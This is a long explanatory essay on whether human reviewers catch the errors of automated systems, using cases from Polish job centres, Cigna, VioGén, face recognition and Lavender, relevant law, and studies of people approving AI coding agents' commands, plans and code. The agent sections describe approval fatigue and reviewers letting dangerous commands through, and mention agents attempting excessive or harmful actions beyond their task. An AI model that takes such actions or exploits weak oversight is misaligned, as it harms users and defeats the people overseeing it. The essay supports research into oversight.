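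The case for these organisational causes rests mostly on inference. Patent examiners searched less when they had less time, which is good evidence about time pressure, but they were not reviewing an AI. According to RSNA, Dratsch has suggested that reviewers who feel accountable for their decisions will be less prone to automation bias, but the mammogram experiment did not test this. The experiments show that people miss errors even without quotas or unequal blame, and Recchia and colleagues' bonus for accuracy did not prevent this. Fair incentives are therefore unlikely to be enough to prevent missed errors, though poor ones could cause an otherwise careful reviewer to miss them.

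Review corrects fewer errors when clerks lack the authority to change answers, even if they do check. Suppose clerks spot 60% of the model's errors but need a supervisor's permission to change an answer, and supervisors reject four out of five objections. If supervisors approve valid objections no more often than mistaken ones, only 12% of the model's errors will be corrected. A clerk who sees most objections rejected also has less reason to look for the next error.

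## Institutions whose reviewers approved almost everything

When Polish job centres began sorting unemployed people by computer in 2014, clerks could change any result they disagreed with. In the first six months they changed about 6 in every 1,000. The rate could be that low because the system was excellent or because the review was useless, and the same uncertainty applies to the other four cases in this section, which come from insurance, policing and war. In each case, the institution could say that a person had made the decision. The evidence ranges from a ministry's own statistics to interviews with anonymous soldiers.

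### Job centres in Poland

Polish job centres used a scoring program from 2014 to 2019 to assign each unemployed person to one of three profiles. People in profile II could apply for the widest range of help, such as training and subsidised work. Those in profile III, about a third of the total, could get almost nothing because few job centres ran the programmes open to them. A clerk asked each person 16 questions and matched the replies to a list of answers the person could not see. The program added eight facts already on file, such as age and sex, and proposed a profile, which the clerk could accept or change.

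*Czy algorytmy wprowadzają w błąd?* (Sztandar-Sztanderska, Kotnarowski and Zieleńska, 2021) reports from ministry data that clerks accepted 99.4% of the proposed profiles in the first half-year. About half the clerks had never changed a profile, and in nearly a third of the offices no one had. Changes probably became more common later, but *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer* (Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska, 2022) reports that they stayed below 4%.

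Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska report in *Changing social citizenship through information technology* that a clerk who changed a profile had to type a justification and saw a warning, highlighted in green, that the system registered every change. In 2014 each clerk was responsible for an average of 234 unemployed people. That December the average interview took 5.2 minutes, or about 20 seconds a question, and in 2015 most took four minutes or less. AlgorithmWatch's *Poland* gives lack of time as the main reason clerks made few changes, and adds that they feared trouble with their supervisors if somebody later questioned a decision. *How context matters* (2025), a study of the same system, criticises research on oversight for concentrating on the limits of human thinking, and argues that policy, organisation, professional standing and the technology itself also influence whether staff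 can oversee a system.

A 2019 survey asked one clerk in each of 190 job centres what they did when a result seemed wrong to them. A third said they never corrected it or usually didn't, while 58% said they always or usually did. So some clerks knowingly approved profiles they thought were wrong. But if the majority answered honestly, most clerks can't have thought many profiles were wrong.

The override rate also understates how much clerks influenced the results, because they could change what went into the program. For example, the list of obstacles to finding work didn't include homelessness, so some clerks ticked "too much competition" for a homeless person and others ticked "health restrictions". In one office, staff made sure that homeless people ended up in profile III whatever their score. The statistics counted these cases as agreement with the computer, although clerks were using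 their own discretion, which could leave people with less help.

The ministry then used the clerks' agreement to defend the program. It presented the scoring as scientific, but as Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues show, it never properly tested whether the scores measured what they were supposed to. It argued instead that the program worked because it had met no mass opposition from staff, and pointed to the 0.58% of profiles that clerks had changed. Its own documents acknowledged that clerks avoided making changes. (It did later add a list of ready-made justifications to make changes easier.)

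The scoring had serious faults. It treated "distance from the labour market" as a hidden trait that influenced a person's age, education and place of residence, but being far from a job can't determine someone's age. The ministry had also adjusted the formula to put about 60% of people in profile II, a target it later raised to 70%. Poland's "employment potential" didn't predict an outcome that officials could check, whereas other countries' systems usually predict how likely a person is to stay out of work. Nobody could therefore say how many people had the wrong profile, and a conscientious clerk had no standard to review against.

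The Supreme Audit Office found the system ineffective and potentially discriminatory, according to AlgorithmWatch. Single mothers, disabled people and rural residents were more likely to be assigned to profile III. The auditors also concluded that the lack of support helped keep people in that group unemployed.

Unemployed people could not appeal against their profiles. On 6 June 2018 Poland's constitutional court, the Trybunał Konstytucyjny, held that the constitution did not require a separate appeal, but struck down the rule that let a minister, rather than parliament, decide which personal data the program used. In an order issued the same day, *Postanowienie z dnia 6 czerwca 2018 r. Sygn. akt S 3/18* (2018), the court observed that the law did not specify whether clerks could correct the program's profiles. Their power to do so came from a handbook. The government abolished the profiling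 in 2019.

### Cigna's batches of refusals

Cigna, one of the largest health insurers in the United States, keeps a list of the diagnoses for which it will pay for each test or procedure. Its PxDx system flags claims that don't match the list. In many states a doctor must review a claim before an insurer can refuse it on medical grounds, so Cigna sent the flagged claims to doctors it employed. A 2023 investigation by ProPublica and The Capitol Forum found that these doctors refused over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

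Cigna's doctors spent a total of 100 hours reviewing the 300,000 refusals, an average of 1.2 seconds each. At that speed, one clerk at the insurance office in the earlier examples could sign off a day's 10,000 claims in three hours and twenty minutes. Former employees said that the doctors saw no patient records and signed the refusals in batches. One former Cigna doctor said it took ten seconds to sign fifty claims.

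The investigation gives no override rate. An internal spreadsheet listed how many PxDx cases each doctor had handled, and former doctors said these were all denials. One doctor had 121,000 in two months. Cigna sent its doctors a scorecard like this every month, so a doctor who opened files would have had visibly lower numbers. ProPublica does not report that Cigna punished anyone for this.

The savings came from the speed of the review. Having a nurse and then a doctor review a claim before refusing it, as was usual, could cost a few hundred dollars, according to former executives, so it made more sense to pay for a cheap test. Once a refusal cost almost nothing, the expense of review no longer protected cheap claims. In 2014 Cigna considered adding a nerve test to the list and estimated that it would refuse 17,800 more claims a year and save $2.4 million, or about $135 a claim. If each refusal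 had cost $200 to process, Cigna would have lost money overall by refusing those claims.

Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". It said that it built the system to speed up payment for routine screenings, that the reviews denied nobody care because they took place after treatment, and that it was incorrect to say its doctors could reject claims without examining them. It declined to explain further. Alan Muney, the doctor who designed PxDx, told the reporters that no doctor or nurse reviewed such claims, and defended the system as a cheap way to refuse claims that Cigna had a right to refuse.

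Muney may be right about many of the claims, since a mismatch between test and diagnosis is sometimes a good reason not to pay. The investigation documents one clear error. Cigna refused to pay $350 for a blood test that had confirmed Nick van Terheyden's vitamin D deficiency. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden had no previously documented deficiency, although only a test could have shown one. An outside doctor then read the medical record and, seven months after the test, found that it had been necessary.

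Cigna expected only 5% of patients to appeal a PxDx refusal. At that rate, about 285,000 of the 300,000 refusals would have stood without anyone reading the file, and nobody knows how many were wrong. Two Cigna members in California sued the company in 2023. The Hospitalist reports that they allege it broke state rules requiring a "thorough, fair, and objective" review. In March 2025, a federal judge dismissed some of the claims and allowed others to continue.

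### VioGén and the risk of domestic violence

Spanish police use software called VioGén to estimate the risk that a woman who reports violence by a partner will suffer more. An officer fills in a form about the case, the software calculates a risk level, and that level determines the woman's protection. At the lowest levels, officers occasionally check on her discreetly. At the highest, they may guard her home or track the man's movements.

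Officers can raise the risk level that VioGén computes if they think the danger is greater. According to AlgorithmWatch's *Automating Society Report 2020*, a 2014 study found that officers kept the computed level in 95% of cases. Eticas' *Auditing the use of AI to assess risk. The case of Viogén* gives the same figure, probably from the same study.

The officers made changes in 5% of cases, far more often than Polish clerks did at first, and they had far better information than Cigna's doctors because they dealt with the woman and her answers. If the women whose levels they raised suffered more violence than others with the same computed score, the officers' judgment improved on the score. None of these reports includes that comparison, the time an officer spends on a case, or what happens to an officer who disagrees with the score. Raising a level probably creates extra work, because the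 police must then provide more protection.

The Interior Ministry has not let outsiders check the system thoroughly. Eticas (2024), a Spanish auditing organisation, offered several times to examine it confidentially and for free. Officials welcomed the offer but did not accept it, and in 2021 Eticas began an external audit with a foundation that supports survivors. Only 35% of the women knew their risk score. Juan José López Ossorio, the psychologist in charge of VioGén, told AlgorithmWatch that the formula was simple and gave most weight to the factors that research had linked to repeated violence, but he would not disclose it.

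Some women whom the system ranked as low risk were later killed, as the head of Eticas notes in an entry in the AI Incident Database. The New York Times reported in 2024 that a judicial review of 98 killings had found that 55 of the women were scored at negligible or low risk. That number is terrible, but it doesn't measure the system's error rate. In 2021 only about one woman in seven who went to the police received protection, according to the Eticas audit. If roughly that share had a medium score or higher, those women were nearly five times as likely to be killed as women with lower scores, even with the extra protection. In that case the score does help identify women at greater risk, even though more than half the deaths were in the much larger group with lower scores. Showing that reviewers missed these cases would require evidence of what the officers could have known at the time.

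The ministry introduced a revised version, VioGén 2, in January 2025, which dropped the lowest risk category.

### Arrests after a face-recognition match

In January 2020 Detroit police wrongly arrested Robert Williams for stealing watches from a shop and held him for about 30 hours. Kashmir Hill reported in *Wrongfully Accused by an Algorithm* (2020) that the state police had run a blurred image from the shop's camera through face-recognition software, which returned an old driving-licence photo of Williams. The document sent to the detectives was labelled in capital letters as an investigative lead and not a positive identification.

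Detectives sought confirmation by showing a security contractor a line-up of six photos that included Williams's, and she picked him out. But she had not seen the theft, only the same video. A line-up is also a weak check on this kind of software, because the software searches for the person who looks most like the image. Anyone it finds will resemble the thief, guilty or not, and probably more than the other five people in the line-up do.

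The size of the database adds to the problem. Suppose the police search ten million photos with software that wrongly matches one unrelated face in a million. They can expect ten innocent lookalikes, and if the thief's photo isn't in the database, every match is wrong. An officer who compares the two pictures and sees a strong resemblance has learned very little, because the resemblance is the reason the photo came up. Independent evidence, such as an alibi, a phone record or a fingerprint, is much more useful.

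The Washington Post's *Arrested by AI* (MacMillan, Ovalle and Schaffer, 2025) counted eight people in the United States whom police had wrongly arrested after a facial recognition match. In every case officers had skipped at least one basic step, such as checking an alibi. The investigation also found 15 police departments that had arrested people based on a match, without independent evidence linking them to the crime. One police report described an uncorroborated result as a "100% match".

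These cases came to light because the charges collapsed, so they can't show how often officers reject a bad match. Departments don't publish that figure or the time officers spend on each match. The eight arrests are a minimum, since an innocent person who pleaded guilty would not appear among them. An officer who doubts a match may have no other suspect, which could discourage careful checking, although nobody has measured this effect.

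Williams settled his lawsuit in June 2024 for $300,000 and a change in police rules. Detroit officers may no longer arrest someone on a face-recognition result alone, or on a photo line-up that follows directly from one. The city also agreed to review past cases in which the technology had led to an arrest warrant.

### Lavender

In April 2024 +972 Magazine and Local Call published Yuval Abraham's *"Lavender"*, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers who had served in the war in Gaza. They said a system called Lavender assessed the population for signs of membership in the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad, and at one point marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants. Early in the war, according to the officers, the army stopped requiring them to examine the intelligence behind each marking. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target before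 authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man, and that he added nothing except a stamp of approval. Others described constant pressure to supply more targets.

The officers also said that the army had approved this use after staff checked a random sample of several hundred markings by hand and found about 90% of them correct. If that is accurate, the army measured its error rate in the right way but used the result to justify a review that could not find the errors, because confirming that a target is male does not show whether the system has confused him with a militant. If the 10% error rate applied to everyone marked, about 3,700 people would have been marked wrongly.

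The Israeli army has denied using an artificial intelligence system to identify terrorist operatives or predict whether someone is one. It described the system in question as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, and said that its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the definitions in international law and the army's directives.

Neither account can be verified from outside. The six officers gave detailed and broadly consistent descriptions, but they were anonymous, and no independent body has published an examination of the system or its records. The two accounts also conflict less than they seem to, since analysts could follow a rule to verify every target while spending only 20 seconds on each.

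### The cases side by side

Costs marked with an asterisk are inferences from how the work was organised.

| | Polish job centres | Cigna's PxDx | VioGén | Face recognition | Lavender, as reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| System's output | A profile that set access to help | Refusal to pay | A risk level that set police protection | Possible matches for a suspect | People marked as militants |
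| What the reviewer saw | The person, their answers and the profile | A batch of claims, without patient files | The woman's case and the computed level | The image and the matching photo | The marked person, with no duty to examine the intelligence |
| Time per case | 5.2 minutes, including the interview | 1.2 seconds | Not published | Not published | About 20 seconds |
| Override rate | 0.58%, later below 4% | Not published | About 5% | Not published | Not published |
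| Cost of disagreeing | Written reason, recorded change, fear of supervisors | Lower monthly numbers* | More protection to provide* | Loss of the only suspect* | Fewer targets, under pressure for more* |
| Independent evidence of errors let through | Unsound scoring, but no count of wrong profiles | One refusal overturned by an outside doctor | 55 of 98 women killed had low scores, but no proof that officers could have known | Eight wrongful arrests | None; officers say an army check found 10% wrong |

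The Polish and Spanish override rates show only that reviewers usually agreed with the system. In the face-recognition arrests and van Terheyden's refusal, a reviewer let an error through, but these cases don't show how common such errors are. If the officers' account is right, the Lavender figures imply that reviewers missed errors on a large scale.

No column contains both an override rate and an independently measured error rate, so nobody can calculate a catch rate for any of the five. Only Cigna's review comes close to being a rubber stamp on its design alone, because a doctor without the patient's file can't find a medical reason to overturn a refusal, however long the review takes. The missing measurements are more frustrating for Poland and Spain, where the reviewers had met the person concerned and could have corrected a mistake.

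### Who answers for the errors

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) that rules requiring a human reviewer can do harm even when officials follow them. He examined 41 such policies, which let governments use algorithms in sensitive decisions if a person supervises the result. The evidence suggests that people are mostly unable to provide the required supervision, so the policies make flawed systems look acceptable. They also let the agency and the software's maker blame the reviewer when something goes wrong.

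Madeleine Clare Elish's term for the reviewer's position is "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash and protects the people inside. *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) describes accidents, including the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447, in which blame fell on the operators nearest to the failure, although they had limited control over the automated system. Blaming the operators protected the technology's reputation.

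In 2023 Detroit police arrested Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant, for a carjacking she had not committed, again after a face-recognition match and a photo line-up. The police chief blamed poor investigative work, not the software. He was partly right, as the detectives had ignored an obvious reason for doubt. But the department had also given them a tool that produces convincing lookalikes and a procedure that treated a line-up as confirmation. The Israeli army's statement similarly places the duty to verify on its analysts. Cigna's refusal letters carried doctors' signatures, although the company had designed a process that didn't require the doctors to open the files.

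The Polish case fits Green's first point better than Elish's. Because a clerk had the final say, the ministry could call the profiling only a recommendation, and then cite the clerks' lack of objections as evidence that the recommendations were good. No clerk took the blame publicly, but the program was easier to defend because clerks could correct the profiling. *TechDispatch #2/2025* (2025), from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), accepts much of this criticism. It warns against using a human in the process to deflect accountability, and recommends that institutions treat a system as if it were deciding on its own when staff rely heavily on its suggestions.

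Green would require an institution to justify a system before using it. An agency would have to show that an algorithm is appropriate for the decision and provide evidence that its proposed form of human oversight works. The public could then review the plan and reject it. An agency with a useful system might spend years collecting evidence while people made worse decisions without the system. But the requirement puts the burden of proof on those who chose the system, and it still allows human review where trials support it, as they do for breast screening.

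Defenders of human review reply that removing people from the process leaves no one to appeal to. European data protection law addresses this concern. As the Trybunał Konstytucyjny noted, the safeguards for automated decisions should usually include the right to obtain human intervention, express one's view and contest the result. Van Terheyden got his money because a person eventually read his file, and a better matching program would not have taken his argument into account.

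The reply is a good defence of appeals but a weaker one of the reviewers in these five cases. In Poland, a clerk took part in every decision, but there was no appeal. Cigna's patients had both a reviewer and an appeal, and the outside doctor, who had access to the medical record and no stake in the first decision, found the error. An institution could stop asking staff to sign thousands of results and have them hear appeals properly instead.

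That exchange only works if people know about a decision and can contest it in time. Most of the women in the Spanish audit didn't know their score, and Cigna counted on 95% of its patients not appealing. Williams could clear his name only after a night in jail, and nobody can appeal an air strike. In such cases the check has to come before the decision takes effect, so an institution that can't show its reviewers catch errors has a reason to avoid the system rather than to remove the reviewers.

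## Approving the actions and code of AI agents

Anthropic, which makes the coding agent Claude Code, paid for an experiment that measured the catch rate of people who approve the actions of AI coding agents. No catch rate exists for any of those five institutions.

A coding agent is a language model that writes software and also acts on the developer's computer by editing files, running commands and fetching web pages. Before a potentially harmful step, it may stop and show a permission prompt, which the developer approves or rejects. To answer well, the developer has to know what the command will do and whether the task requires it, but the prompt may not make either clear. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) gives the example of a request to run a file called setup.py, which looks routine but permits whatever code the file contains. Wu, Wermke and colleagues point out in *From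 Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) that a command can delete data or expose a password without leaving any trace in the finished code, so the developer may not notice the harm later either.

*TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) recorded 4,265 sessions of real work by 43 developers. The median session had 25 tool calls (single steps such as running a command or editing a file), but the average was 101, and one session in ten had 176 or more. While an agent was working on a request, it made a call about every 24 seconds on average. These figures are an upper limit on the number of approval prompts, since many calls need no approval and developers can approve a whole class of commands at once.

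### One dangerous command per session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for a coding study. The testers worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not which behaviour the study measured. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. The dangerous command never ran, even if the tester approved it. The swapped prompt was a seeded error, which is a known error placed among ordinary cases to measure how often reviewers catch it.

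The testers rejected 143 of the 1,053 commands, a catch rate of 13.6%. An automated check that Anthropic had built to replace the prompts blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89%.

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tester rejected it | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

Adding the testers' review to the check would have made little difference. They rejected only 6 of the 116 commands that the check allowed, so using both would have stopped 943 commands instead of 937. They might do better in a system that showed them only a few doubtful commands, but the experiment didn't test that.

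Anthropic had an interest in these results, which it published in a product announcement to justify a change. From 14 August 2026, new sessions on several of its paid plans would use the automated check by default instead of asking the user. Testers also had no project of their own to lose, and some may have assumed that nothing in a test environment could do real damage. But they knew that somebody was evaluating them, which could have made them more careful than usual. Developers at work might do much better than 13.6%, but even four times that rate would be only 54%.

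The 89% may overstate how well the check works, because the planted commands were clearly dangerous. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an earlier test on 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions, of which the check missed 17%. Some of those actions were in the test set because an employee had refused them, so people do stop some dangerous actions. The experiment also gives no false override rate, but in the earlier test the check wrongly blocked 0.4% of harmless actions in ordinary work.

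Anthropic's comparison of real sessions is weaker evidence. Anthropic took sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had a model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3% of the flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check. But users weren't randomly assigned to a mode, and those who chose manual approval may have been doing riskier work. The percentages also depend on what the safety systems flag. If those systems flagged twice as many harmless sessions in one mode, that mode's share with serious harm would fall by almost half, even if both modes were equally safe.

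An experiment by Yan, which Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) summarise in *Let the Agent Do It?*, also found that people approve actions they should stop. The 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions, some of which went beyond its task. Most of those excessive actions went ahead because a person had explicitly approved them. Rules that people wrote in advance blocked fewer excessive actions than reviewing each action did. For most of the rules, people chose "ask", which postponed the decision until the agent was running.

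### Approval fatigue

Anthropic reports that users approve 97% of Claude Code's permission prompts; it earlier reported 93%. It attributes such rates partly to approval fatigue, in which people who approve many requests stop paying close attention to them. The approval rate alone is weak evidence of fatigue, since careful users would also approve almost everything if dangerous commands were rare.

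The testers caught about 17% of the planted commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's catch rate stayed the same. Fatigue could explain this decline, but testers who got through 50 prompts may also have been clicking through quickly from the start, and a long run of harmless commands may have made a dangerous one easier to miss. Anthropic doesn't report how the researchers chose when to swap the prompt, so the timing may also have affected the results.

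Developers describe similar habits. Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 practitioners and surveyed 115. Of the 107 who answered the survey's questions about permissions, 48% said they read permission requests carefully, 34% said they skimmed them and 21% said they approved them by default (respondents could choose several answers). A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something every ten seconds defeats the point of working faster.

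Anthropic found that 62% of users had at some time turned approval off or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, which are typed instructions to the operating system. A quarter of interactive sessions started with approval off. After a user clicks "don't ask again", later commands run without the user seeing them, so the 97% figure covers only the remaining prompts. The Decoder reports that users give the agent more freedom as they gain experience. Wu and colleagues note that experienced users also interrupt it more often, so some may now watch the work instead of approving each step.

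Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. The advice depends on people paying more attention when more is at stake, and the evidence on this conflicts. In Salerno and colleagues' survey, 77% of respondents said they looked more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges. But in Wu and colleagues' survey of 203 developers, the 65 who worked on safety-critical systems reported approving actions without close review more often than the others did, for six of the seven kinds of action.

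Developers who knew about the risks weren't more careful either. Of those who had heard of a security or privacy problem involving agents, 70% often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 43% of the rest. Heavy users may hear of more problems and face more prompts, but the difference remained after adjusting for how often and how long people had used agents. Wu and colleagues did not aim for a representative sample and relied on self-reports, so the result gives reason to doubt that warnings help but doesn't prove that they don't.

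### Why plans draw more objections

Claude Code can also propose a plan before it starts work. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of prompts for single actions, probably partly because plans show them more. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), plans and previews of file changes give the reviewer the most information, while a raw one-line command, the usual form of prompt, gives the least.

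A plan also describes the work in terms that the developer can compare with the original request. Suppose a developer at the claims office asks an agent to remove duplicate claims from a test database. If the agent plans to delete every claim with the same surname and date as another, the developer can see that this would delete genuine claims too. But if the plan is sound and the agent then runs the command on the live database, the only clue may be one wrong server name in a long line of code.

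Most problems that make developers intervene are visible in an agent's plan. In Wu and colleagues' survey, 65% said they intervened because the agent had misunderstood the task or was heading in the wrong direction, and 54% because it had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach. Only 34% mentioned a risky or destructive command.

Rejecting a plan also wastes little work, because the agent hasn't carried it out yet. For *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers who regularly used agents, and found that these developers drafted plans with the agent over several rounds. Many rejections may therefore be requests for a better draft. Rejecting a command is less useful because the agent may look for another way to do the same thing. Salerno and colleagues recommend that tools let people distinguish refusing one action from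 ruling out the whole approach.

The 39% does not measure the share of errors that users catch, because Anthropic planted no errors in the plans. Users may simply have found more in the plans to dislike. Reviewing a plan also does not replace reviewing actions, since a good plan can still lead to a dangerous command. The developers studied by Dhanorkar and colleagues often treated the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done, and they rarely watched it work. They gave their agents fairly small tasks, so this was less risky for them than it might be for others. Twelve of the 17 developers worked at the same technology company as the researchers, so their habits may not be typical.

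### Reviewing code when output doubles

Developers who carefully review their agents' code may still approve the agents' actions without close review. Wu and colleagues found that 61% of developers who said they carefully reviewed most or all of the code their agents wrote often approved at least one kind of action without close review, compared with 67% of other developers. The difference was not statistically significant.

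Careful code review is hard to keep up, and 69% of Wu and colleagues' respondents agreed that reading line by line can't keep pace with agents. Some of the developers Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed took passing tests as proof that the code was correct, which is safe only if the tests are thorough. One developer had read every line of a feature, decided it looked right and shipped it, though the programming language had been new to them a month earlier. Others were stricter, and one said they read and approved every line because colleagues relied on them to know exactly how the code worked.

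He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, measured the effect of volume at a mid-sized software company. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within a year. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

| | Earlier | By April 2026 |
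|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share with any human review | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| Share with an automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests at the company grew 3.1 times, partly because more developers were contributing, while the number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times. For every 100 pull requests before the rise, there were about 310 after it. If the percentages in the table apply to the same periods, the number with a written comment rose from about 39 to 65, and the number that no human reviewed rose from about 11 to 99. So reviewers commented on more pull requests than before, but that number grew much more slowly than the total.

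Studies of other projects give a mixed picture:

- *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers code from 224 organisations. The share of pull requests with a human review was typically about 8 percentage points lower when there were signs of AI use, but this gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor. Human comments per thousand lines of code declined.
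- *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests written by a person with AI closed without an explicit review.
- *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four of five agents received more comments on average than human ones, yet were merged faster.

He and colleagues also found slightly more human comments on AI-written pull requests than on others by the same author in the same month, after adjusting for size. So reviewers may examine AI-written changes as closely as any others, even as the growing volume leaves more changes with no human review. But comments are an imperfect measure of attention, since reviewers may write more of them only because the code has more faults.

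### What flat merge and revert rates show

Two common measures of quality changed little at He and colleagues' company despite the thinner review. The merge rate, the share of pull requests that the company accepted, fell from 91% to 85%, though He and colleagues call it "essentially flat". The revert rate, the share of pull requests that undo an earlier change, fell slightly.

A steady merge rate is weak evidence of review quality because it depends on both the code and the reviewers. Suppose that 10% of proposed changes are faulty, and reviewers reject 80% of those and accept all the sound ones. The merge rate is 92%. If the share of faulty changes doubles to 20% and reviewers reject only 40% of them, the merge rate is still 92%, but the faulty changes that get through rise from 2% of all proposals to 12%.

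The revert rate is more informative because it reflects what happened after the merge. If reviewers had started letting through many obvious faults, developers would probably have undone more changes. He and colleagues also found no sign that authors opened unusually many bug fixes in the two weeks after merging AI-written changes. They reasonably take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

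Slower or less visible damage could still have occurred. A revert happens only when somebody notices a fault, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo the change rather than repair it. A security hole may go unnoticed for years, and code that is hard to maintain may never cause a revert. The number of failures can also grow while the revert rate stays steady. If 1% of pull requests are reverts, a company that grows from 1,000 pull requests a month to 3,100 goes from 10 reverts a month to 31.

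The company in effect removed human review from part of its work, and the revert rate did not rise. This could be because the missing reviews had been rubber stamps, because the automated reviewers caught the same faults, or because the faults hadn't surfaced by April 2026. He and colleagues' data can't distinguish between these explanations. Code review also teaches a second person how the code works, so that they may be able to repair it later, and the two rates don't measure this benefit.

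## Testing whether a review is real

Unlike a software company reviewing code, a bank, an insurer or a government department may have to know whether its reviews were rubber stamps, because its decisions can be unlawful if no person really took part in them.

### What the law requires

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The right has exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises, all with safeguards. Because of the word "solely", an office whose clerks sign every refusal can argue that Article 22 doesn't apply to it.

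*OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, weakens that argument. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told her the score but kept its weightings secret, and said its clients made the decisions. The Court held that the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, the agency could avoid explaining its score by calling it mere preparation, and the lender couldn't explain a score it hadn't calculated.

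The Court relied on a German court's finding that banks refused a loan in almost all cases where the applicant's score was too low. Verfassungsblog (2023), a legal commentary site, points out that the score counts as a decision because of this finding. Evidence of what staff do with an output can thus matter more than who signs the refusal letter. But the Court set no percentage threshold for refusals, and it didn't examine how bank staff used the scores. If the scores were good, staff who checked every application carefully might also refuse nearly all low-scoring applicants.

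The EU's AI Act is more detailed. Article 14 requires systems that the Act classes as high-risk to be designed so that people can understand their limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, and disregard or reverse it. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority. Neither duty applies yet. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), an amending law moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. In the opinion column *AI's human in the loop means you*, McClune (2026) complains that nobody says exactly how to comply. Article 14 does not set a catch rate or prescribe a test.

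Section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, fully in force since 5 February 2026, replaced Article 22 in Britain's version of the GDPR. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". Organisations may now make such decisions more freely, though tighter limits apply when they use sensitive data such as health records. They must tell people about the decisions, and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. The Act doesn't define "meaningful", but ministers can specify cases that do or don't count. The test for the intelligence services is much weaker. Their process need only include "an opportunity for a human being to accept, reject or influence the decision", so it would pass even if an official approved everything unread.

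The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the British regulator, gives a fuller definition in its draft guidance, *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). It says the person should have the authority to change the decision, understand the system's logic and limitations, and consider the relevant data before the decision takes effect. This applies to every decision, so spot checks aren't enough. If the claims office sent only its 1,000 least certain claims to clerks, the other 9,000 would be solely automated, however good its audits were.

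*Humans in the lead* (2026), a report by London's public-sector technology office (LOTI) and the law firm Shoosmiths, notes that whether a decision counts as solely automated depends partly on human review. Organisations therefore have a reason to describe a weak review as meaningful. A draft impact assessment by the ICO (2026) refers to evidence that organisations implement meaningful human involvement inconsistently.

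Arizona has a narrower rule for health insurance. HB 2175, as the Arizona Legislature passed it, requires a medical director to review a claim individually before the insurer denies it as medically unnecessary. The director must exercise independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation. According to the Arizona House of Representatives' summary, *HB 2175*, the rule also covers requests for approval before treatment and took effect on 1 July 2026. An earlier version of the bill would have banned using AI to deny such claims. The final wording lets insurers use AI but should rule out signing refusals in batches, as Cigna's doctors reportedly did.

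In these texts, a real review requires a reviewer who has the authority to change the outcome, the competence to judge it, the information it depends on, and enough time.

| | Authority | Competence | Information | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 22 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Power to disregard or reverse the output | Competence and training | Understanding of the system's limits and output | Not specified |
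| UK's 2025 Act | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| ICO's draft guidance | Discretion to alter the decision | Training and qualifications | The data behind the decision | Before the decision takes effect, with no minimum |
| Arizona's HB 2175 | Independent judgement | A medical director | More than a recommendation | Individual review, with no minimum |

The EDPS uses a slightly different list, from Sterz and colleagues (2024). It includes "fitting intentions", meaning that the reviewer wants to reduce the risk to the people affected. No certificate or handbook can establish that, so an auditor has to measure what reviewers do.

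### Override rate against error rate

Most offices already record how often reviewers change the system's answer. An auditor who also knows how often the system is wrong can calculate what that figure ought to be. With e, c and f again standing for the error rate, the catch rate and the false override rate:

expected override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

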